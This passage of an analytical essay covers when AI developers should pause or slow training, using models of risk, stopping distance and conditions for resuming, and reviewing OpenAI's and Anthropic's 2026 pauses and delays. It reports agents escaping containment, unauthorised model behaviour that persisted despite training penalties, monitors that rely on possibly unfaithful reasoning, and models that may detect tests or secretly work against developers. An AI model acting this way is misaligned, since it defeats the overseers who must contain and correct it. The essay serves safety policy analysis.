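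Carlsmith regards leaving out future people as a glaring moral omission. He weighs delay against two background risks, a 0.75% yearly chance that a person dies and an assumed 0.1% yearly chance that something other than AI destroys civilisation. On these figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks safety research could easily achieve that for some years, though maybe not for decades. Bostrom's 97% isn't directly comparable, because it is a limit on total risk and Carlsmith's figure is a yearly reduction in risk, but together they show that moral assumptions can matter more than any plausible improvement in the forecast.

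Who makes the decision also matters. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept a higher risk. A company's incentives can be similarly skewed. If the hypothetical developer bore only a quarter of the loss, it would calculate a cut-off of 20%, and the wider forecast would barely justify a pause. This is a good reason for someone outside the company to set the cut-off.

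Regulators can set a maximum probability of catastrophe instead of putting a value on the loss. AI Futures Project, for example, suggests a limit of 1% existential risk per company per month. Three companies each running this risk for 18 months would together have about a 42% chance of causing a catastrophe. The group acknowledges that its limit is high and notes that American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure only once in a billion flight hours. But it doubts that regulators could get AI companies much lower while keeping the United States ahead of China. The limit still involves a value judgement, but the public can see and dispute it.

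### When a pause brings its own risks

If a pause adds a probability $r$ of catastrophe by some other route, the condition becomes

$$(q_0 - q_1 - r)L > C.$$

The four-month pause reduces the chance of failure by 19.5 percentage points, and its drawbacks are equivalent to adding 5 points. It therefore remains worthwhile unless it also creates more than 14.5 points of new risk.

Politicians and company leaders worry most about rivals. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Companies have the same problem with each other. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing, whatever the other does.

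Carlsmith thinks the incentives may be less bleak. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, you have good reason to race too. But if the rival is going slowly, racing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, which is probably not worth the extra power. Each side then does best by matching the other, which is called a stag hunt. Convincing a rival that you will go slowly can be enough to make it do the same. Carlsmith recognises that this fails if the rival doesn't believe in the danger.

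A developer with a lead can also pause for a while without falling behind, which he calls "burning a lead". AI Futures Project puts America's lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods. It adds that a fast-moving company with weak security may hand its newest capabilities to a rival. If these estimates are roughly right, Bessent's objection is convincing against an indefinite American halt but much weaker against a pause of a few months.

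Carlsmith also worries that international limits could concentrate power over AI in a few hands, and that a badly run pause could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. Both risks are hard to quantify and depend heavily on how a government designs the pause.

### When waiting brings information

Pausing can be worthwhile even if nobody yet knows whether the danger is real, because evidence may arrive in the meantime. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing from learning by waiting. A firm that scales up a technology finds out what it does, but can't undo the step. Waiting keeps the option of stopping, although it delays the benefits.

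In one model of regulation, a technology is either good or bad, and the firm developing it knows at least as much about it as the regulator but doesn't bear all the harm. The best worst-case policy is provably an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as it learns more. Other policies may do as well in the worst case, but this is the only one that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later. If the firm privately learns something worrying, it can go slower than the cap, and society is no worse off. If the firm is reckless, the cap holds it to the pace the regulator would have chosen. The proof assumes that the regulator can measure the scale of the technology and enforce the cap, both of which would be hard with frontier AI.

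Good information would be very valuable to the invented developer. Suppose a one-month test could show for certain whether its mitigations would fail within eight months. The developer could pause for that month and extend the pause by three months only if the test showed they would fail, which has a 21% chance. The expected cost is $0.25C + 0.21 \times 0.75C$, or about $0.41C$, less than half the cost of always pausing for four months.

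Real tests are much weaker. Bostrom models a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk of catastrophe, so a system with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time and one with a 10% risk passes 90%. If the developer initially thinks it is equally likely to have either system, a pass lowers the probability that it has the riskier one only from 50% to 47%. Repeated tests of this kind can reveal a very dangerous system, but they can't easily distinguish a fairly safe one from one twice as risky. Bostrom therefore recommends a policy that responds to each new result rather than one that fixes the launch date in advance.

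He also expects the most useful learning to come late. Once researchers have the actual system to study, he thinks safety could improve very fast for weeks or months, then more slowly. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and pause briefly before deploying it fully.

A reader's comment on the online post *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* disputes part of this reasoning, arguing that developers can end a pause and continue slowly if safety research turns out to need more advanced models. The reader adds that people who ask how anyone would know when to end a pause should also ask how anyone would know it was safe to continue. Barnett and Thiergart's objection to late testing also applies to Bostrom's plan, because a misaligned model could do harm before the planned pause begins.

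### Stopping distance

Westover says that a company that plans to stop only when its models become dangerous is like a driver who plans to brake near the edge of a cliff. The plan can fail even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, because the brakes may work more slowly than expected.

A developer can estimate its own stopping distance. Suppose $t_r$ months pass between the warning and the first cut in research, and progress then falls steadily to zero over $t_b$ months. With a doubling time of $T$ months, models will still gain

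$$d = \frac{t_r + t_b/2}{T}$$

doublings before they stop improving. If managers act within a month and research winds down over two, a developer whose effective compute doubles every four months will stop after half a doubling. If they argue for three months, the wind-down takes six, and effective compute doubles every two months, it will stop after three. That is six times as far, and would use up everything the invented developer has left.

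Stopping is likely to be slow. The developer may already have trained stronger models that it has not yet tested, and staff can keep improving tools and post-training after a large training run stops. AI Futures Project warns that government officials who plan to wait for a milestone may change their minds, or may still be debating whether AI has reached it when AI passes a more dangerous one. Westover adds that rivals have little reason to believe a promise to stop later. A company that accepts the disadvantages of slowing now is more convincing, and gives governments more time to negotiate.

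Slowing down early also has a drawback. The AI Futures Project points out that a constant cut in research compute adds most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. Time is more valuable later, when the danger is greater and better AI can help with safety research. Westover accepts that stopping for too long could let an adversary build powerful AI first.

A developer can get some of the benefit of stopping early, without giving up much, by running a drill. It could order a practice stop, record how long the last run takes to end and how long staff take to lose access, and use those times in the formula. If the drill takes two months longer than planned, the developer needs to order the real stop two months earlier.

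### Gan's model of a ceiling and a deadline

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a November 2026 paper by Gan, considers a regulator that promises to keep the danger below a fixed monthly ceiling and not to delay development long enough for a rival to overtake. It has to make both promises without knowing how productive safety research will be.

The model starts when AI fully automates coding and ends when it outperforms top experts at almost everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. The monthly hazard, the rate at which humans irreversibly lose control of AI, is

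$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\frac{dF}{dt}\right]e^{-S}.$$

Here $F$ is capability, and $h(F)$ is the danger of running a model at that level, which lasts as long as the model is in use. The danger of advancing to a stronger model is $k(F)$ per unit of capability gained, so it arises only while capability is rising. $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) in $S$ halves both dangers.

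Slowing down doesn't always reduce the total risk, because running the current model is risky as well as advancing to the next one. Suppose running a model carries a 0.5% risk each month, and advancing to the next one carries a 3% risk however long it takes. The total risk is about 4.5% if the step takes three months and about 6% if it takes six. The slower pace is safer only if the extra three months of safety research cut the risk by more than 1.5 percentage points.

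The regulator caps the hazard at 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 0.016 a month each. The deadline allows 12 months of delay at every level of capability, because the rival would need about a year to catch up. Development can therefore last at most 18 + 12 = 30 months.

Without safety research, running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 per month, about 57 times the ceiling. To meet the ceiling, safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times ($\log_2 57$). At Gan's reference productivity, and with all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so meeting the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months. That fits within the 30-month limit. If safety research is less than 57% (17.2/30) as productive as the reference, no schedule can meet both the ceiling and the 30-month limit.

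The 17.2-month minimum leaves no compute for building the stronger models. Gan's practical plan is to spend the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then follow the original 18-month path. Because compute quadruples during that year, capability research then needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as the reference. At exactly 69%, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years of service.

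The plan depends on early safety knowledge still protecting later models. Gan also considers a case in which safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve, but half of what researchers learn early stops being useful. In that case, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves from the beginning to about month nine. The probability of catastrophe is 27% with the later pause and 30% with the immediate one, both above the ceiling. This gives some support to Bostrom's preference for waiting, but three percentage points is a small gain given the risk that the later pause won't happen on time. At full speed, the hazard passes the ceiling at about month 13, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

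If safety research achieves nothing, slowing capability research by limiting it to 7.7% of compute would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because each model would stay in use for longer. Taking compute from customers avoids that problem. Gan calculates in the companion paper on compute allocation that this could cut the risk from 75% to 51%, but customers would lose 11.5% of the service they would otherwise receive during the 18 months.

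These percentages are not forecasts. The 75% risk, the 18 months, the number of companies and the year's lead over a rival are the AI Futures Project's judgements in a worked example, and nobody has measured them. Gan also derived the reference productivity from the group's guess that good regulation would cut the risk to 40%, treating that regulation as a year-long pause. Other forecasters put the starting risk much lower, but the 57% and 69% requirements stay the same if the regulator's ceiling falls in proportion.

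The method of calculating the minimum time is more useful than the figures. A developer can divide the number of times it needs to halve the risk by the rate at which its own safety work has achieved such halvings. For instance, cutting successful misuse attempts from 1% to 0.1% takes 3.3 halvings. If past improvements to its filters halved the rate every two months, the developer needs almost seven months. If it can pause for only three, it should start that work now or plan a narrower deployment.

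### Conditions for resuming

A pause doesn't restore any margin by itself. At its faster pace, the second invented developer was one doubling short of the buffer it needed. If it stops training and does nothing else, neither its current model nor the failure point changes, so it will still be one doubling short when it resumes. A stronger monitor that moved the failure point out by two doublings would give it one doubling more than it needs.

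A pause without better mitigations can leave the developer worse off, because attackers keep learning and new chips keep arriving. If the extra compute shortens the doubling time from 2 months to 1.6 when training resumes, the buffer the developer needs grows from five doublings to six, leaving it two short. AI Futures Project calls compute that builds up during an international agreement "dry tinder", because it could fuel very fast progress once the agreement ends. The group's simplest proposal would require companies to use all their compute for customers, which would leave none for their safety researchers. The group would prefer to reserve some for safety, but says this would complicate enforcement.

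The conditions for resuming should therefore specify improvements as well as a date. The invented developer could write them like this:

- The new monitor catches at least 95% of hidden tasks planted by an outside assessor, including tasks given to the strongest model the company has.
- The spare margin is above zero at the low end of its range, using the pace expected after the pause.
- Staff have fixed the fault that led to the pause and rechecked every other mitigation that relied on the same assumption.
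- A named executive makes the decision, and somebody outside the training team can veto it.
- Training restarts at a limited speed, with a full set of tests after the first doubling.
- If the developer hasn't met these conditions by the review date, it must publish its reasons for extending the pause, restricting its models further or halting.

The developer also has to decide how much proof to require. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* argues that even if there is an 80% chance that a model isn't secretly working against its developer, confirming this may be very hard. Raising confidence from 80% to 99% would take evidence about 25 times as likely to appear if the model is safe as if it isn't. Good behaviour in tests can't provide much evidence of that kind when the model may recognise that it is being tested.

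Carlsmith warns against demanding an impossible standard, such as a formal proof of safety, because other dangers continue during a pause. He suggests weighing the harms of further delay against its benefits. By that comparison, the best time to resume in the earlier table is after four months, when the chance of failure is still 1.4%. He doubts that one long pause would solve the problem for good, and would prefer restraints that apply at each new level of capability and can realistically be met. Researchers would need permission to study real AI systems during a pause, since a ban on all AI work would stop much of the research that the pause was meant to make time for.

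This comparison can also show that the pause isn't working. If four months pass and the new monitor is no better than the old one, a fifth month of the same work is unlikely to help. The developer then has to try a different mitigation, limit its models to uses that existing mitigations can protect, or halt.

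## What developers did in 2026 when safeguards lagged

Two companies publicly faced this kind of decision in the second half of 2026. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and stopped work on its most capable models in September, both times after security incidents in which its agents got past the limits meant to contain them. Anthropic postponed the training of its next model in November.

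| Decision | Work that stopped | How long | Work that continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release | Two weeks, and longer for the largest planned run | Smaller training runs and tests |
| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models, and running them with tools | September 20 to October 1 | ChatGPT and other customer services |
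| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Other research, and all current models |

### OpenAI's August pause

On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached "Critical" for cybersecurity, the threshold at which its policy requires safeguards during development. OpenAI was still building some of those safeguards. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had monitored the work it considered riskiest, such as frontier reinforcement learning runs, but not every run in which a model used tools. Many of its research systems also needed stronger isolation from the internet. The safety buffer was already negative, because the model existed before the safeguards it required.

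During the two weeks, OpenAI strengthened its research systems, had people attack them to look for weaknesses, and extended its monitoring. Staff must now pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. The monitors rely partly on models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what a model is trying to do. Fortune (2026) reported that Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, knew of this risk and said that OpenAI had designed its training to make models less likely to conceal their aims.

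OpenAI then restarted its work gradually, checking each kind separately. It moved safety research to the new systems first, which is a good order because mitigations can then improve before models do. On August 18, a significant number of workloads were still on hold, and so was the largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI wanted evidence from smaller runs that its models were aligned before starting the largest one. The mitigations therefore took longer than the two-week figure suggests.

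The new monitoring also uses compute, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of the amount needed to run the models being monitored. On a fixed compute budget, a developer that adds this monitoring could run those models about 17% less.

OpenAI's account of the pause doesn't mention an earlier estimate of when its containment would fall behind. It describes a response to an incident and to a preliminary finding about Astra. If the company had set an alert threshold one lead time earlier, it could have begun the same work while its models were weaker.

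### OpenAI's September pause

The repaired containment failed again on September 20, 33 days after OpenAI described the repairs. This time the monitoring worked well. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that an alert went off within 15 minutes and reached reviewers three minutes later. Fast detection limited the harm, but OpenAI still stopped training because it had lost one of its reasons for thinking the work was safe.

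Before resuming, the company added blocks in two independent layers of protection. It also decided never to restart the affected run, although its training already penalised the behaviour that had caused the trouble. Instead, it planned a new run with more alignment measures. This was costly but probably sensible, since a model that misbehaves despite a penalty may have learned something that patching the sandbox will not remove. The decision also suggests that the margin was thin in alignment as well as in containment.

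OpenAI said that it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). This condition is better than a bare date because it covers mitigations as well as time. But it doesn't specify a test result or who has to be confident, so outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had met it. The company also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was more persistent at completing tasks, but that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. On the same day, OpenAI published its guidelines requiring safety cases for frontier training runs.

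The pause lasted eleven days. The second invented developer needs six months because it has to build a stronger mitigation, while OpenAI's immediate task was to close a known gap in one it already had. On November 18, OpenAI described larger changes, including a system in which frontier training has no internet connection and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) adds that OpenAI can stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order. This helps when a model is doing harm, but does little to shorten the time managers take to give the order.

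OpenAI does not appear to have published a projection before this pause either. It did warn that it might have to pause again as its models improved. An August forecast that the repaired containment would last six months would have been wrong in less than five weeks.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic acted before an incident forced it to. On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January to allow time to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei wrote that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Twenty days before the announcement, Anthropic had said that it had met its threshold for automated research.

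Amodei's explanation implies a projection, since it compares today's mitigations with a model that does not exist yet, which is how a safety buffer should work. But Anthropic has not published how far it expected the next model to exceed its mitigations, or what standard it must meet by January. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Without a published standard, outsiders will not know whether Anthropic resumed training because it had solved the problem or because the planned delay had ended.

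Anthropic reassigned staff as well as delaying training. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that more than 100 technical employees moved from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (running models) to projects such as alignment. By late September, 北京商报 had already reported that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability teams and suspended non-essential training.

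A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay might be a normal gap in Anthropic's schedule, with the chips used for post-training until the next pre-training run was ready. Another replied that moving so many researchers was a real sacrifice. Both could be right, and an evaluator inside the company could settle much of the question by comparing the original training schedule with how Anthropic used its chips in December.

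Even if the delay is entirely genuine, it may not slow capabilities much. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in an AI Futures Project simulation, the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the later run can start with better methods. The benefit depends mainly on whether Anthropic finishes its security and alignment work before the stronger model exists. Six weeks is short for that, since part of Anthropic's earlier set of stronger protections was still unfinished after more than a year.

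### What a waiting period buys

Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic is also introducing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones. Amodei proposes that the law require a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could increase substantially. This requirement would apply to frontier models significantly more capable than their predecessors. During the wait, the company could train and test the new model but not use it to make later models more capable.

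A wait of this kind slows the acceleration of research, not research itself. Staff keep working with the previous model, so the pace stays level for the length of the wait and only then starts to rise. Take the second invented developer again, with three doublings left and a pace that starts at a quarter of a doubling per month. If newer models are the only cause of its acceleration, its pace doubles every $D$ months, and the wait lasts $w$ months, then the three doublings last for the $t$ that solves

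$$\frac{w}{4} + \frac{D}{4\ln 2}\left(2^{(t-w)/D} - 1\right) = 3.$$

The table shows how many months the developer has to spare beyond the eight it needs to respond, if its mitigations do not improve in the meantime:

| Waiting period | Pace doubles every year | Pace doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| 14 days | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| 60 days | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 90 days | 2.2 | 1.1 |

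When the pace doubles every six months, a 14-day wait leaves the developer about six days short, while a 60-day wait leaves more than two weeks to spare. If the pace is fast but steady, waiting doesn't help, because there is no further acceleration to postpone.

This calculation leaves out one effect, which is that slower research also delays the models that would have sped up later research. The AI Futures Project's simulation includes it. Lifland reports these median delays, which have wide uncertainty:

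| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Both waits are shorter than the six months the invented developer needs to build a stronger monitor, and the seven and a half months Anthropic took to build its internal method of finding jailbreaks. They are better suited to testing. METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, which would just fit into Anthropic's two weeks. METR's study of Anthropic's pace took eleven weeks, which would fit into 90 days but not 60. Testers can therefore discover during a wait that a mitigation is missing, but the wait will usually end before anyone can build it, so a failed test should extend the wait automatically.

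Amodei's wording would let safety researchers use the new model immediately, which could help mitigations catch up. Regulators would have to distinguish safety research from capability research and define "significantly greater". A company that could release ten small improvements, each below the limit, would never have to wait. Lifland's estimates for the legal proposal generously assume that every improvement counts and that the rule starts in January 2027.

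### OpenAI's proposal for limits relative to people

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of restraint in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want frontier developers to agree on limits to how much more capable than people superintelligence may become. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, writes that the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable, and that a developer has to show it has enough safeguards before it passes each capability threshold.

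Like a failure point, the limit moves further out as mitigations improve. OpenAI would measure progress towards it with perplexity, and wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

Those two choices are hard to combine, because two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how accurately their written reasoning reflects their actual reasoning. A developer would need to test monitoring separately, for example by measuring the share of planted hidden tasks that its monitor catches. It would also need to set the limit far enough before the point where monitoring fails to leave time to respond.

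Another problem with measuring models against people is that people increasingly work with AI. If a person using the newest model counts as more capable, each new model raises the limit on the next one. OpenAI could avoid this by measuring whether people can oversee a model without help from it or closely related models.

Altman and Brockman do not propose a level for the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or say what should happen to a company that breaks the rules. They leave society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short comment on the post, the education writer Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That fairly describes what binds OpenAI today. Still, a rule requiring the developer to prove its safeguards before each step would be stricter than most current policies,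 if someone else judged the proof.

### Pausing, pacing and adapting

The AI Futures Project thinks these measures are far too small. Lifland argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and they would then go as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland favors this plan because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, much longer than America's lead over China.

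Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. If he no longer believed the last point, he writes, Anthropic would stop. In his September essay, Amodei argued that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He considers today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so extra time has become much more useful.

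Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long alignment will take. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, domestic rules might be enough, especially since he thinks American companies are up to a year ahead of China. Lifland thinks alignment will take many years, in which case no American lead is long enough. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how long it will take. The AI Futures Project estimates that Amodei's legal waiting period would postpone the most dangerous milestones by two to five months, and Anthropic's 14-day version by two to four weeks, both short of even the year or two Amodei wrote about. He calls the company's actions first steps, and by his own argument more are needed.

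Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, questions Amodei's "race to the top" strategy, in which Anthropic adopts good safety practices and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. Amodei accepts that this works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks that even Anthropic's best practices are badly inadequate, so getting rivals to copy them does little to make up for pushing those rivals to race. Copying would be more useful if the practice were a tested safety margin with a rule for stopping, because a six-week delay with no published standard gives rivals little to copy.

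Others object to who is making the proposals. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. The charge has some basis, because a rule that slows every company equally preserves the leader's position, and large companies can more easily afford costly assessments. But a waiting period most hurts the company whose new models would speed up its research most, and that may well be Anthropic. Amodei also opposes weakening liability law and wants federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. Neither position would protect an established company from lawsuits or stricter rules.

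Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares Sacks's suspicion of self-interest but draws the opposite conclusion, that the rules should be tougher and the industry shouldn't police itself. In a shorter version, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. He also rejects the comparison between evaluators like METR and bank supervisors, because the supervisors are backed by the threat of serious government penalties. The same criticism applies to safety buffers, since an evaluator can find that a company's margin is gone but can't currently make the company stop.

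Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan dispute how much the companies' pace matters. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. They urge institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence.

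For harms that depend on many organisations adopting AI, such as widespread job losses, this is a good reason to expect more time than a count of doublings suggests. It is much less reassuring about a model that sabotages its developer or helps a single attacker, since neither harm depends on institutions changing. Both of OpenAI's pauses involved models that were still inside the company. Resilience can help in these cases too, by making an attack less damaging, which moves the failure point further out. But a hospital may take years to replace its vulnerable software, so that work has to start long before a model can exploit it.

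### Pausing alone

Company policies give little assurance that a developer will stop while its rivals continue. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause regardless of what its competitors did, but it removed that promise in version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026 and can now consider its rivals' actions when deciding whether to pause.

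Nine months later, Anthropic delayed its next model anyway. Dropping the promise therefore did not stop the company from acting alone, but it left the company free to decide when to pause, for how long and by what standard. A developer with that freedom may choose a pause it finds manageable instead of the one its safety margin requires.

A rival can lead a developer to choose a shorter, riskier pause. In the previous section's example, a four-month pause gave the hypothetical developer a net benefit equivalent to cutting risk by 14.5 percentage points. Suppose a rival is two months behind, and falling behind it would harm the developer as much as another 10 points of risk. The net benefit of a four-month pause then drops to 4.5 points, while that of a two-month pause remains 10.1. The developer would choose two months and accept an 8.3% chance of failure, about six times as high as after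 a four-month pause.

Pausing can still be worthwhile when the rival is already ahead, though the developer may decide that its own restraint is pointless because the rival could cause the catastrophe first. Suppose the rival has a 50% chance of causing the same catastrophe whatever the developer does. A four-month pause then lowers the total risk by almost 10 points instead of 19.5, which is still about twice the reduction needed to justify the pause. The pause stops being worthwhile only if the rival's chance exceeds roughly 74%. Commercial pressure on a company that has fallen behind is a greater obstacle, because the company loses customers and staff now in return for a safety benefit that nobody can see.

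A company that trusts itself more than its rivals also has a reason to continue. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley illustrates this with an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic develops AI quickly, and a 60% chance if somebody else does. On those numbers, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. But if staff at a rival company believed the same about themselves, at least one of the two would be wrong and both would keep racing. The example also assumes that the company stops for good, so it is not an argument against a delay short enough for the company to keep its lead.

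When OpenAI paused in August 2026, Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In early September, Pachocki urged "extreme caution" and expected AI companies to slow down voluntarily (Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI*, 2026). Altman then told staff about a possible voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, although Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that agreement could be difficult. OpenAI paused without such an agreement and later said it had done so "at a real competitive cost".

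OpenAI has since argued that careful companies need shared rules so they are not left behind. It had already asked for mandatory national requirements based on capability in Lehane (2026), *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. The Decoder points out that the company called for a coordinated slowdown of frontier development "when needed" in the same post that lists an automated AI researcher among its goals. That goal conflicts with a slowdown, because such a researcher would shorten everyone's doubling time, including that of a rival who felt obliged to match it.

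Investors did not punish Anthropic for its six-week delay. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, ABC News reported. One day's price change is weak evidence, and investors may have judged that six weeks would cost the company little. They might react differently to a six-month delay.
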